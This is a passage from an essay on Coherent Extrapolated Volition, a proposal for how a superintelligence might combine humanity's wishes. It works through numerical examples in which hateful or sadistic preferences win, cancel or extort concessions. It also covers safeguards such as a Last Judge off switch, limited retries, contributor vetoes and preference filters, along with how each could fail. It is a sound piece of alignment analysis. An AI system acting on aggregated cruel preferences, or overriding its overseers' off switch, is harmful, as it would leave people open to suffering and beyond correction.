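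*The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) reviews research on beliefs that people connect with their basic sense of right and wrong. People tend to hold such beliefs with great confidence, as absolute truths, and become unwilling to look for information that might correct them, whether or not they are right. These convictions can lead to intolerance and violence. Inflexible thinking in general is associated with support for violent extremism, though *The Role of Flexibility in the Formation and Maintenance of Extreme Beliefs* notes that little research exists on its role in how extreme beliefs develop.

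Some of this certainty is unjustified. *Metacognitive Failure as a Feature of Those Holding Radical Beliefs* (Rollwage, Dolan and Fleming, 2018) reports that, in two samples of 381 and 417 people, those with radical political beliefs had less insight into whether their own judgments were correct, even on a task unrelated to politics. Knowing more should correct overconfidence about facts, but the punisher is certain about what murderers deserve, which the machine can't check against the facts.

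Certainty isn't always a bad sign. Decety and colleagues also point out that moral conviction gives people the courage to stand up against injustice even when they suffer for it. If a machine had weighed the wishes of Americans in 1850, giving extra weight to certainty would have helped abolitionists as well as slaveholders who were sure God was on their side. It would have done least for people who disliked slavery but worried about property rights.

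A designer could limit the advantage by treating everyone as at least a little unsure. If muddle and spread each had a minimum of 0.3, the punisher's weight would fall from 0.81 to 0.44, and her doubtful opponent's would stay at 0.15. This rule ignores content too, though a designer who chose it to weaken fanatics would have had content in mind. It would also cut the weight of a mother's wish that nobody hurt her child by nearly half, if she was as sure of it as the punisher is of hell.

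## Combining everyone: when hateful wants cancel, win or extort

The punisher's wish for hell outweighs her doubtful opponent's objection by more than five to one, but they are two of roughly eight billion people. To decide whether to build hell, the machine has to combine their wishes with everyone else's.

### What counts as agreement

Yudkowsky says coherence increases as more people actively want something, and as they want it with stronger emotion or out of a more settled philosophy. Coherence decreases as more people actively oppose what the others want, though muddled opposition reduces it less. He adds that countering coherence should be easier than creating it, so victims and their friends need fairly little support to stop the machine from hurting them.

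This protects people from the machine but not from one another. Suppose the sadist owns enough computing power to create a victim and torment it himself. He only needs the machine not to interfere. The people who want to stop him need the machine to act, so they are now the ones who need wide support, and a fairly small group that dislikes interference could block them.

These rules may not apply to the most important decision, since Yudkowsky made them optional so that a strong enough win could replace the whole procedure. He doesn't say how strong the win must be, but he suggests that the machine might have enough information to write the successor if it assigned 99 percent probability to between 78 and 82 percent of humanity agreeing on some proposition. In the same essay, he imagines that 80 percent of humanity turn out to be selfish.

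### Whether hatreds cancel

Yudkowsky offers a reason to expect kind wishes to prevail when the machine combines everyone's. He says that mutual hatreds cancel, as between Israelis and Palestinians, Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, or India and Pakistan. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King love everyone, so their wishes "add up instead of cancelling out". He compares such wishes to the photons in a laser, any number of which can share the same state, and hatred to electrons, no two of which can.

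Suppose there are two villages of 500 people, and each wants the other burned. Burning both villages would satisfy both hatreds, so the hatreds don't cancel each other. Instead, each village's wish not to burn cancels the other's hatred. For either village, 500 people want it burned and 500 object, so there is no agreement to act on. Anyone elsewhere who likes peace also objects to both burnings. The argument works for mutual enemies as long as they care about their own safety at least as much as about revenge, which most people probably do.

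Love narrower than Gandhi's can also add up across people. If a mother in each village wants only her own children to be safe, the machine can grant both wishes. Very few people love everyone, so this makes Yudkowsky's argument stronger than his examples suggest.

But hatreds add up when many people hate the same small group. The follower's sect has forty members. If 2,000 townspeople want them humiliated, only those forty are certain to object. Even people who are fighting each other can hate the same group. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants fought each other, and both executed Anabaptists, members of a small movement that baptized adults.

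The punisher's hatred is especially likely to add up across people, because nearly every society condemns murderers. The six-country survey found consistent endorsers in every country, and a punisher in Turkey and one in Ohio could support the same hell for murderers. They would disagree about who else belongs there. One might add blasphemers, and the other people who execute blasphemers. Those additions could cancel, leaving a hell for the murderers both want punished.

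### Victims without a vote

The sect's forty members can at least object, but the victims in Yudkowsky's bad scenario don't exist yet. The selfish 80 percent vote for a rule that lets others create and torture them. He expects ordinary selfishness to stop a majority from voting itself into hell, but it doesn't protect future victims. The rule passes because the only voters who lose are the 20 percent who care about fairness. He adds that the majority might also rewrite the procedure to exclude everyone else.

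Arbital explains why only people alive now would get a vote. Living people can object if the programmers leave them out, so including all of them is a simple rule that people might agree on. Other mammals might have preferences that we would regret including. The dead can't object, and the living can still decide to take their wishes into account. The rule would, oddly, give votes to murderers but not to the people they murdered.

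Yudkowsky thinks that a small minority of vegans could protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could provide for them, so a few strong objections should outweigh the majority's mild preference. But he accepts that a minority's objections would not protect artificial people if 90 percent of people got enough pleasure from ruling them as "God-Emperors".

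If the machine adds up how strongly people care, ten objectors who care as much as possible can outweigh ninety owners only if each owner cares less than a ninth as much. With twenty objectors and eighty owners, the limit is a quarter. Most of the owners needn't be malicious, and some might keep artificial servants without wanting them to suffer. But a rule that permits this would also cover the sadist. Yudkowsky proposes checks on the result partly because of cases like this.

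### How many punishers it would take

In the earlier worked example, the punisher's "do" weighed about 0.812 and her mild opponent's "don't" weighed about 0.151. Now suppose that everyone on Earth resembles one of these two people, and that the machine adds up the weights on each side. If *p* is the share of punishers, they prevail when

0.812*p* > 0.151(1 − *p*)

which means that *p* must be greater than 0.151 ÷ 0.963, or about 15.7 percent. Fewer than one person in six could get hell built while everyone else mildly objected.

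That figure falls within the 7 to 25 percent of survey respondents who consistently endorse endless punishment. But the survey measured people's present views, and the weights are invented. If only 5 percent of adults still wanted hell after extrapolation, the opponents would outweigh the punishers by about three and a half to one.

Under the calculation, a narrow win is also enough, whereas Yudkowsky wants blocking to be easier than acting. Multiplying every objection by a fixed number is one way to give blockers a further advantage.

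| How many times each objection counts | Share of punishers needed to prevail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.7% |
| 2 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 35.8% |
| 5 | 48.2% |
| 10 | 65.1% |

The punishers need a majority once each objection is multiplied by about 5.4. But a high multiplier also makes it easy to block good things. If objections are multiplied by ten, and both sides feel equally strongly and are equally sure, slightly more than 9 percent of humanity can stop the machine from curing a disease.

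The punishers need fewer people when others are indifferent. If four-fifths of humanity don't care whether the machine builds hell, the punishers need only 15.7 percent of the remaining fifth, or about 3 percent of everyone. Strong opposition raises the required share, from 15.7 to about 22.6 percent if a tenth of humanity opposes hell as strongly and surely as the punishers want it.

The people who would be sent to hell make surprisingly little difference. If they are 1 percent of humanity and each of their objections has the maximum weight of 1, the required share rises only to 16.6 percent, because there are so few of them.

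### What other counting rules would do

In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), Thomas Cederborg, who has written several critiques of CEV, finds similar problems with rules more familiar than the invented formula. A voting rule that meets the Condorcet criterion always picks the option that would beat every other option in a two-way vote, if there is one. He imagines that 51 percent of people agree about everything and think it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49 percent as much as possible. Their option wins every two-way vote, so a machine following the rule would carry it out even if they cared very little about it.

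In ordinary politics, a majority with only a weak wish to persecute a minority has good reason to hold back, because persecution could start a civil war. A superintelligence could remove that risk. Cederborg argues that a rule can work well for electing officials, whom courts and rivals restrain, and still be dangerous when it controls a machine that nobody can resist.

The machine could avoid this by counting how much people care, but then it would need a common scale for different people's feelings. One method rescales everyone's preferences to have the same variance, so that each person's ratings are equally spread out around their own average. Cederborg objects that this gives enormous power to someone like Bob, who wants one outcome and considers all others equally worthless.

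Suppose there are *N* possible outcomes, and an ordinary person likes half of them and dislikes the other half. After rescaling, the gap between an outcome she likes and one she dislikes is 2. Bob rates almost all outcomes the same, so the method has to stretch his ratings to give them the same variance as hers, and the gap between his one good outcome and the rest becomes about √*N*. He can outvote eight billion ordinary people who all dislike his outcome if √*N* is more than 16 billion, which means *N* must be more than about 2.6 × 10²⁰. A superintelligence choosing how to arrange the world, or how to design its successor, would have far more possible outcomes than that.

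If Bob's one good outcome involved everyone else being in agony, he would still win. The formula in the worked example avoids this by limiting strength to 1, but someone then has to decide how strong a feeling must be to count as a 1, and Bob and the punisher would both say that theirs qualifies.

### Bargaining with people who want harm

Arbital suggests a parliament in which each person has a delegate, who can spend limited influence on the issues that person cares about most. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed such a parliament in 2009 to help a single person who is unsure which moral theory to follow. The delegates bargain as if a random draw would decide the vote, although no draw takes place. Each delegate therefore has to consider what would happen if a random person became dictator.

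This solves the problem of the barely interested majority. If the delegates for 51 percent of people refuse to compromise, they have to act as though the other side had a 49 percent chance of getting everything it wants. They would gladly give up a persecution they hardly care about to avoid that risk.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) pointed out that the same arrangement rewards people who want others to suffer. A reader suggested the problem would appear even with five people, some cake and some spanking. Suppose four of them would share the cake, and a share is worth 1 to each of the four. The fifth is greedy and would eat all of it. If they can't agree, a random person decides, so each of the four has a four-in-five chance of a share, worth 0.8. Each would therefore give up at most 0.2 to reach a deal with him.

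Now suppose the fifth person is a sadist who would spank the other four, and each of them rates a spanking at −8. With no deal, each of the four has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 8, or −0.8. They would rather let him have all the cake, which leaves them at 0. They would even agree to a light spanking that each of them rated at −0.5. The sadist can demand much more than the greedy man, even though both have the same chance of becoming dictator.

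Yudkowsky gives a similar example for all of humanity. Suppose 1 percent of people would create hell for everyone but themselves, and the rest would create heaven for everyone. Heaven is worth 1, nothing is worth 0, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For someone outside the 1 percent, the random draw is worth

0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

Getting nothing is slightly better than that, so the 99 percent would concede the entire future to the 1 percent in exchange for not being harmed.

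If a share *s* of people want hell for others, the draw is worth nothing when (1 − *s*) − 100*s* = 0, so *s* = 1/101, or about 0.99 percent. A group below that share can still extort something, and a larger one can make people accept actual harm.

| Share who want hell for others | Value of the draw to everyone else | The most they would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.90 | A tenth of heaven |
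| 0.5% | 0.50 | Half of heaven |
| 0.99% | 0 | All of heaven |
| 2% | −1.02 | All of heaven, and some suffering |

These figures assume that everyone else would use a turn as dictator to create heaven for all. If many people would look after only themselves, the draw would be worth less, and fewer haters could extort just as much.

In Cederborg's own, harsher example, a tiny group of fanatics thinks everyone else is a heretic who deserves the worst punishment possible. The fanatics would give up a small chance of that punishment for a large chance of a lesser one, and the heretics' delegates agree because the worst punishment terrifies them. Under the lesser punishment, the machine creates 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for 10¹⁵ years. The only limit on the lesser punishment is that the machine must be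 able to devise a far worse one.

These people want the suffering for its own sake, so they would choose it even if nobody offered them anything to stop. Refusing to pay is often a good response to extortion, because a blackmailer who gets nothing has less reason to make threats, but it wouldn't give these people less reason to cause suffering.

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note he added to Arbital in 2023. He called people who really want to ruin things for others "spoilants", and agreed that they were more than enough reason not to use a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably notice the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV. He conceded a lot about the parliament and about human competence, but his note doesn't show that every way of combining people has the same flaw, and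 the original essay didn't use a random draw.

### Whether such wants would survive

One reply is that hardly anyone would still want hell for others after extrapolation. Cederborg assumes that the delegates represent people perfectly, so he can study only the bargaining. If the fanatics' extrapolated selves no longer wanted to punish heretics, their delegates wouldn't ask for it. Habryka's argument in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* supports this reply, since he thinks very few zealots would choose to keep important false beliefs.

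But Habryka was asking what would happen if a machine followed one person's volition. If people who love others' suffering are rare, that person probably isn't one of them, but a parliament of all humanity would include them all.

If 10 percent of people want endless punishment today, more than nine in ten of them would have to give up that desire for the group to fall below the break-even share. If 25 percent want it, about 96 in 100 would have to. The conditions might achieve that, but they would also have to change people who approve of their own hatred. Even if only one adult in a thousand still wanted hell for others, the rest would concede up to a tenth of heaven.

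The break-even share also depends on how bad hell is. If hell is *r* times as bad as heaven is good, the share is 1/(1 + *r*), so under this rule people who want worse harm have more bargaining power. A superintelligence might create joys as intense as the worst pain, which would make *r* equal to 1 and raise the break-even share to half of humanity. But it might also invent worse pains, and if *r* were 1,000, one person in a thousand would be enough to extort everything.

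### Three ways to change the rules

If the designer dropped the random draw, the extortionists would lose their advantage. But as Cederborg points out, a 51 percent majority would then have no reason to compromise and could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

Another option is to keep the draw but allow only Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Nobody could vote to have heretics tortured, because the heretics would be worse off. Cederborg objects that this rule would leave no permitted option, because among billions of people, someone will be worse off whatever a powerful machine does, even if it does nothing. The punisher might consider a machine that spared murderers worse than no machine, while the murderers would object to one that punished them. She might accept something else instead, but the arrangement fails if even one person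 on each side refuses every offer.

Cederborg prefers to give each person a say over which preferences about them the machine considers. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, he uses an ordinary man called Steve as an example. The machine would consider someone else's preference about Steve only if that preference showed concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the machine considering it. The same rule would protect everyone whose wishes the machine extrapolates.

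This rule deals with most of the hateful wants considered so far. The machine would ignore the town's wish to humiliate the sect. It would also ignore the punisher's wish for murderers to burn, unless the murderers approved of it, and the father's wish for revenge, even if that wish survived every condition. Fanatics could no longer win concessions by demanding the worst punishment. The neighbors of a murderer couldn't have him locked up just because they hated him, but they could still ask the machine to protect their lives.

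It is less clear what counts as concern for someone's well-being. The town might want to take the sect's children away and raise them in the town's religion, and sincerely mean it kindly. As Cederborg states the rule, a preference that shows concern doesn't also need the approval of the person it is about. If the machine required both, parents would need their infant's approval before their wishes for the infant could count.

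Cederborg accepts that an AI following his rule would no longer do what humanity wants. He gives the example of Dave, who cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants Dave to change, everyone feels equally strongly, and nobody has any view about individual freedom. An AI that did what the group wanted would change Dave, but one that gave him a say would leave him alone. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* compares a group and its members to a man and his cells. What is good for the group can be bad for its members, just as a man who wants to be uploaded to a computer may be content for every cell in his body to die.

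The essay's question-and-answer section contains an early version of this dispute. A questioner was uneasy that a majority could override people's rights. Yudkowsky asked if he would want a small minority's idea of a right to have power over him, and he replied, "Not over me, but over themselves." Yudkowsky objected that this would build individual control into the first version. He thought humanity could move from a collective procedure to an individual one but not the other way, so any mistake in the rules dividing people's affairs would be permanent. This is a good reason to choose those rules carefully, but a less convincing reason to start with none, because people already in hell may not get a chance to correct that mistake.

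Cederborg's rule also protects only the people whose wishes the machine extrapolates, so it wouldn't help beings that the selfish majority allowed others to create. If the machine refused to let the sadist hurt a living stranger, he could ask it to create a new person to hurt. The designer could extend the rule to every mind that might exist, but would then have to decide which minds count, a question Yudkowsky wanted to leave to humanity.

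## Adding a rule against hatred, and what it costs in neutrality

A designer who doubts that extrapolation and counting will protect people can add a safeguard. Yudkowsky's essay and Arbital discuss six, listed here roughly from lightest to heaviest.

| Safeguard | Whom it would stop | Whose judgment it brings in | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Last Judge with an off switch | Anyone whose wish visibly spoils the future | One person's | The judge stops a good future that shocks him, or passes a bad one that he likes |
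| Up to three tries | Depends on the later designs | The programmers' | They keep trying until they get the answer they wanted |
| A vote by contributors, then a fallback | The sadist, perhaps the punisher | The project's backers' | Most of humanity loses its say |
| More weight for the wise and kind | The sadist, perhaps the punisher | Whoever defines the words | "Wise" comes to mean "agrees with us" |
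| Compassion without hatred | The father, the follower, the ashamed hater | The programmers' | The sadist and the punisher get through |
| A bill of rights | All five, as far as the rights reach | The programmers', perhaps forever | A badly worded right binds everyone |

Yudkowsky accepts the judge and the retries, and years later he suggested the contributors' vote. He rejects making the other three part of the starting procedure.

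### The off switch

The Last Judge accepts or rejects the predicted outcome. Yudkowsky would want this judge to be tolerant, because he thinks even a good future is certain to contain something that horrifies people today. He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the year 2000. Most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. A judge who shared their views could have rejected a future in which the slaves were free.

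Even a good judge might get some cases wrong. Suppose humanity decides that infants must follow their own wishes, although no six-month-old wishes to become an adult human. The judge sees weeping parents, reads learned justifications for what happened to their children, and has to decide whether to shut everything down. Yudkowsky doesn't expect such a future, but he says he would get at least one of ten such questions wrong.

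A hell for murderers would be easier to judge, if the judge noticed it. But a judge from the follower's town might see forty people humiliated in the street and find nothing wrong. A judge who did object could spare them only by also giving up the cures for diseases.

The switch is deliberately crude because, if the judge could send back comments, the programmers could revise the machine until it gave them the future they preferred. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if he says no, so that nobody learns what he saw. Leaving out the check would remove the temptation to meddle, but an undetected mistake could then turn the world into paperclips.

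Yudkowsky's claim that a judge's no leaves humanity no worse off than before is true only if delay is safe. In the same essay, he expects careless programmers to kill everyone sooner or later, so a judge who stops the machine for the sake of forty people may be risking billions of lives. A conscientious judge might therefore approve a future with some cruelty in it.

### Three tries

If the answer is no, the programmers could try a different procedure. Yudkowsky would allow them about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future. One bit is a choice between two options, so a choice among three is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. He would be extremely reluctant to see anyone go through sixteen procedures, which would be 4 bits. Arbital adds the practical concern that after a dozen tries, the version that passes is probably just the first one whose remaining flaws are all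 hidden.

Counting bits ignores what the options are. For a later attempt, Yudkowsky suggests extrapolating an idealized human with a push towards altruism, or an imaginary civilization of people in the "99% niceness bracket". That civilization would contain no sadists and probably no punishers. But somebody would have to define niceness. Picking out one person in a hundred also takes about 6.6 bits by the same arithmetic.

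So he refuses to build kindness into the first version but would accept a civilization selected for kindness as a replacement. He could answer that the programmers would consult real people first and turn to imaginary ones only if the real people's answer was too terrible to use. That order is reasonable, but programmers who know they can fall back on a nicer version have less reason to accept an answer they merely dislike.

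### A vote for the people who built it

Arbital's scheme tries to control that temptation. It is meant for a world where most people remain selfish even after extrapolation, and it has four steps:

1. The machine extrapolates everyone.
2. It extrapolates the project's contributors, with more weight for those who contributed more, and asks them only whether everyone's result is acceptable.
3. If they say no, it extrapolates everyone again, but leaves out the parts of people that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
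4. The contributors vote on the new result. If they say no again, the machine shuts down.

The machine also removes some strategic thinking by deleting people's worries about the vote, so that the threat of rejection doesn't change what they ask for. The contributors may reject a result only if they find it too horrible to allow, not just because they prefer the fallback. Because their extrapolated selves do the voting, they are less likely than a Last Judge to panic at an interracial marriage.

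Yudkowsky sees "poetic justice" in the fallback, since someone who would have ignored everyone else has little ground to complain when everyone else ignores him. The rule is more neutral than a rule in favor of kindness because it depends on how people would treat each other's wishes, not on which wishes they have.

The sadist fails the test, since he would never consult the stranger. The punisher might pass, because she could consult everyone on Earth, including murderers, and then build her hell. The al-Qaeda programmers would pass easily, because they have already decided to extrapolate the whole world's volition. A ruler who forced his religion on people for the good of their souls might also pass, since he does care about their welfare.

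In Arbital's example, 90 percent of people are selfish, so the fallback would throw out much of what they want. Nobody applies the same test to the contributors, so an investor still gets a vote even if he would ignore everybody else given the chance, and his vote counts for more if he paid more.

### Better people, better feelings, better laws

A designer could instead give more weight to people who are wise and kind. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes this because it amounts to taking away other people's votes. He also thinks it achieves little, because if the best people aren't good enough, the machine has to extrapolate them further, and it could do the same for everyone. That reply works for the ashamed hater, who improves as the machine extrapolates her. But the sadist could stay cruel however far the machine extrapolates him, so it matters whether he starts with a full vote.

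A rule to extrapolate compassion but not hatred would miss the two hardest cases. The sadist enjoys hurting the stranger but doesn't hate him. The punisher appeals to justice, and compassion for murdered children may be part of what drives her. The rule would mostly apply to the father and the follower, whom facts and arguments might have changed anyway. It could also exclude useful hatred, such as the hatred of slavery that motivated many people who worked to end it.

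A bill of rights could protect the stranger regardless of anyone's motives. But if each right independently had a 30 percent chance of being a mistake, in line with Yudkowsky's estimate, a list of ten would have less than a 3 percent chance of containing no mistakes. A single right would have a 70 percent chance of being sound, and a right not to be tortured is probably less likely than most to be a mistake. His argument is therefore much stronger against a long list than against a short one.

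Even a single right needs interpreting. If the machine took it as a ban on severe pain, it might stop people from running ultramarathons. Yudkowsky mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from pain and distress but disregard their liberty. He thinks moral rules make sense to people because people share hundreds of feelings that fill in what the rules leave out. A machine with only the rules would ignore everything else people care about.

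### Dennis and al-Qaeda

Yudkowsky's main objection to filters is that other designers would want permission to add filters too. He introduces Dennis, who calls the proposal unfair because he thinks fairness requires that he own the world outright. Yudkowsky asks everyone else what he should do about Dennis. They can't tell Yudkowsky to give them the world instead, because he deletes the adviser's own name from any advice before reading it. They have to recommend a general policy, and hardly anyone would recommend listening to people like Dennis. Yudkowsky adds that people call the proposal unfair only on Dennis's behalf, never on their own.

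The al-Qaeda programmers are under the same restriction, since the American atheist would never agree to extrapolate only Muslims. If Yudkowsky may leave out hatred because he is sure it is bad, they may leave out unbelief because they are just as sure it is bad. He says they would "sharply advise" him against adding a bill of rights.

A designer might try to avoid the problem by having the machine find wise and kind people to follow. If the programmers define "wise" and "kind", though, they have in effect chosen the rulers, which Yudkowsky calls "taking over the world by proxy". He asks whether you would want al-Qaeda's programmers to do that, though he concedes it might work out if they had the machine extrapolate their chosen wise men.

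He also argues that any addition makes the system more complicated and more likely to fail, and may rule out something that made more sense than the designer thought. Humanity might have turned out kind without help, in which case the designer, "using lesser intelligence and lesser niceness", would have spoiled its chance to decide for itself. In his view, either humanity has the power to decide or the programmers do, and fixing the answer beforehand makes consulting humanity a farce.

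The policy's wording matters a lot. "Leave out whatever you are sure is bad" is terrible advice to give al-Qaeda. "Leave out the wish that someone suffer for no further purpose" is better, and it names no person or religion. Al-Qaeda's programmers might even accept it, since they may find tormenting a stranger for fun as vile as an atheist does. They would be more reluctant to spare the wicked, but a ban on man-made hells could still appeal to them if they believe that judgment belongs to God. People with opposite values might therefore agree on a rule against cruelty, though they would not agree on one against blasphemy.

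Yudkowsky could reply that a rule with such wide support is unnecessary, because humanity's volition would adopt it anyway. But wide support is not always enough. Under the random draw that Cederborg criticized, 1 percent of people could extort the other 99 percent, however firmly they agreed that torture was wrong.

### Declining to help

One of Yudkowsky's answers is hard to reconcile with his case against filters. He says he highly values people getting what they want but would "decline to help" with certain things even if people wanted them with coherent volitions. He adds that he thinks it proper for a CEV "to say the same".

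His personal refusal is easy to explain, since he may decline to build a machine, or switch it off before the final launch, much as he would decline to murder Steve for Fred. But if humanity coherently wants something and the machine won't do it, the machine must be following some standard other than humanity's wishes. Somebody has to supply that standard, which would be a filter on content.

Yudkowsky could say that the standard comes from people themselves, who may want a machine that refuses certain requests even when they make them. A man who gives a friend his car keys before a party wants this kind of refusal. But if most people, on reflection, wanted a hell and saw no reason to limit what they could ask for, this explanation would give the machine no grounds to refuse. Yudkowsky calls the remark only one person's opinion, so it may be a hope about the result and not part of the design.

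A rule that lets the machine refuse to help with something is at least milder than a rule that makes the machine prevent it. If al-Qaeda's machine refused to play music, people could still sing, but they couldn't if it prevented music. Most people would much rather live under the refusal, so a designer who limits himself to refusals takes less power over others. A machine that refused to act on hatred wouldn't build the punisher's hell, but the sadist could still torment someone with his own equipment. And if people depended on the machine for food and medicine, its refusals could be as harsh as prohibitions.

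### Harsanyi's reason for leaving malice out

Harsanyi had fewer doubts about filtering. According to Chang's *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (2000), Harsanyi removed "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice" from the total, even when the people with these wants knew all the facts and had reasoned carefully.

His reason was that utilitarians count people's preferences out of goodwill towards everyone. Goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite. Harsanyi wrote that the sadist remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". His wishes for food, friends and music still count, but not his wish for the stranger's pain.

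Goodwill towards everyone can justify this filter but not a filter against unbelief, because it includes goodwill towards unbelievers and so gives no reason to ignore what they want for themselves. Yudkowsky could use this argument, because he says the project's aim is "to actually help humans; as opposed to, say, harming them". A programmer who thinks that God's honor matters more than human welfare would reject it, since goodwill isn't his reason for counting people's wishes.

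The rule would ignore the ashamed hater's envy even if she were proud of it. The punisher is harder to classify because she would deny that she acts from malice. But Chang notes that Harsanyi also left moral preferences out of the total and counted only personal ones. If her wish for hell is a moral preference, Harsanyi's total would exclude it for that reason.

The philosopher Robert Goodin calls such rules "input filters", because they remove a preference before anyone adds it up. In *Laundering preferences* (Goodin 1995), he considers the problem that a simple count of satisfaction doesn't distinguish a starving person's meal from a sadist's pleasure. People usually respond by adding rights that protect the victim. Goodin thinks they give up on preferences too soon and should try to clean the dirty ones first. Chang reports that Goodin justifies this by appeal to the decision process itself,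 since choosing to add up preferences affects which ones can count.

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, saw rights as a substitute for such a filter. A ballot doesn't show whether someone voted against a minority out of contempt or for a practical reason, so a constitution protects certain liberties from any majority. A machine with a detailed model of every voter's mind could distinguish these motives, so it could filter more precisely and rely less on rights. But its designer would have to tell it how to sort millions of mixed motives.

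### Why a discount would not be enough

Chang explains that reducing the weight of malice, instead of removing it altogether, can fail because hatred doesn't have to be intense to outweigh the victims' suffering if enough people share it. Bernard Williams imagined a majority so prejudiced that it finds even the presence of a small minority unpleasant. R. M. Hare answered a similar case by saying that no actual Nazi hated Jews intensely enough to outweigh their suffering. But Harsanyi himself admitted that a large enough ratio of haters to victims would make the sum favor genocide.

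Suppose, for illustration, that each victim loses 1,000 units of well-being and each hater gains 1. The haters prevail once they outnumber the victims by more than a thousand to one. If the machine discounts hatred by 99 percent, the ratio must exceed a hundred thousand to one, which for a sect of forty means more than 4 million haters. Muddle, spread and distance work in the same way, so they can raise the number of haters needed, but a large enough number would still prevail.

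Hare also suggested that societies should discourage harmful desires and hope that people give them up. Chang replies that we would oppose genocide even if we knew that the majority's hatred would never change. Extrapolation is a more thorough version of what Hare hoped for, and Chang's reply applies to the hatred that remains after it.

### The critics of laundering

Dworkin's version excludes every preference about how other people should fare. He argued that counting such preferences gives some people double weight, since a popular person gets his admirers' support on top of his own vote. H. L. A. Hart, a British legal philosopher, objected that excluding them gives too little weight to the people who hold them. Chang agrees with Hart on this point, arguing that counting these preferences looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that they shouldn't count. Chang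 still excludes them, on the ground that they deny other people equal concern.

Harsanyi also faces a charge of inconsistency. *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes his statement that people's personal preferences ultimately define social utility. It is hard to see how that can be true if a theorist first excludes some of those preferences. Heath (1988) argues that putting Harsanyi's theory into practice would probably require violating one of its own basic principles, and that the theory has disturbing implications for individual liberty.

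Correcting a mistake is different from deleting a motive, although the London Review of Books' *Human Welfare* describes both as "idealisation", the use of cleaned-up preferences in place of actual ones. The father, once he knows about the latrine, would agree that his old wish was a mistake, but the sadist never agrees. Harsanyi's rule against "spurious" preferences is closer to a correction. It discards wants that aren't really the person's own, such as a compulsive hand-washer's wish to wash again or a taste someone has talked himself into because it is fashionable. It could also discard a follower's hatred of the sect if he had only convinced himself that he felt it.

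Harsanyi's list also includes resentment, and people who feel resentment have often been wronged. The victims of an unrepentant rapist want him punished partly because they resent him. A poor man may want a fairer share of the land both because his children are hungry and because he envies the landlord. The machine would have to count the hunger and ignore the envy, although the man himself may not know how much each motivates him.

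A designer could try to be more even-handed by excluding kind wishes about other people as well as cruel ones, as Dworkin proposed and Harsanyi later agreed. This treats Gandhi and the sadist alike, but it also excludes objections to a stranger's torture made for the stranger's sake. The stranger's own wish not to suffer still counts, but beings who don't exist yet have no wishes to count, and other people's wishes on their behalf would be excluded. Harsanyi's earlier rule excludes only cruel wishes, so it would count concern for these future beings, but it is less neutral.

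Chang points out that Dworkin's rule has odd results even for harmless people. Under it, a utilitarian government would ignore the satisfaction that environmentalists get from recycling and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang would let people's moral views count when those views concern their own lives. The punisher could then refuse to live next door to a murderer, but she could not have him burned.

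Ng (1999) would count the happiness that people feel at others' happiness, but not a concern for others that makes the person who feels it no happier. Few people who want to filter out malice would want to apply the same distinction to cruelty, because the machine would then count a sadist's pleasure and ignore the wishes of a punisher who took no pleasure in hell.

### A floor that no wish can override

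Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose limits that even humanity's extrapolated wishes could not override. They are writing about how to train AI systems today, and they say an AI should aim at competence, meaning that it actually solves people's problems, within the constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They call this a floor and would let systems adapt to local values above it.

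Kazeev and Phan argue against following people's present values by pointing to views that many people hold. About 30 percent of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment. Well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. Kazeev and Phan see no neutral option for an AI between going along with such views and overriding them. Extrapolation adds the possibility that people would change their minds, but if they wouldn't, the AI faces the same choice.

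They object that in CEV the standard of correctness is still what humanity would want. If idealized humanity approved of kind lies, a machine following that volition would tell them, which the floor would forbid. They argue that knowing more and thinking faster presuppose accuracy and competence, so Yudkowsky's proposal already includes half of the floor.

The floor would do little to prevent cruelty. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean that rules are predictable and apply to everyone alike, whatever their content. A hell for murderers could meet that standard if its laws were published, its verdicts were accurate and the rich got no exceptions. So could a law that let anyone torture the beings he created on his own computer. The sect would gain some protection against selective enforcement, though a ban on all unlicensed religions might affect only the sect. Requiring honesty could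 even hurt the murderers, because it would stop the machine from satisfying the punisher with a convincing fake hell.

Kazeev and Phan keep separate safety limits on requests that are lawful but harmful, and they would have to rely mainly on those limits to screen out malice. But the limits are hard to defend in the way they defend the floor. Critics say the floor is a Western bundle of values. Kazeev and Phan admit that their defense comes from a tradition, but reply that each item can be checked against something other than public opinion. One can check accuracy against reality and honesty against what the system itself represents as true, but there is no such check for whether a murderer deserves endless pain.

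### Was the unfiltered version neutral?

Ignoring the content of people's wants is itself a moral position, because it treats that content as morally irrelevant. Sen and Williams observe in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982) that one can see a moral principle as a rule about which information to leave out. Chang recounts that Sen compared a government that takes money from a rich man to help a poor one with a government that lets one man torture another for pleasure. If each person ends up with the same level of satisfaction in both cases, the two are equally good under any theory that counts only satisfaction.

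Giving everyone now alive an equal vote is also a choice. An unsigned comment on Arbital suggests that a rich woman might want votes weighted by present influence, a traditionalist might want to include the dead, and a mother of many might want to include future generations. The commenter doubts that any rule is so natural that nobody could argue for another. If a person became dictator and wanted to be fair, people could justifiably object whether he divided everything equally or left everything as it was.

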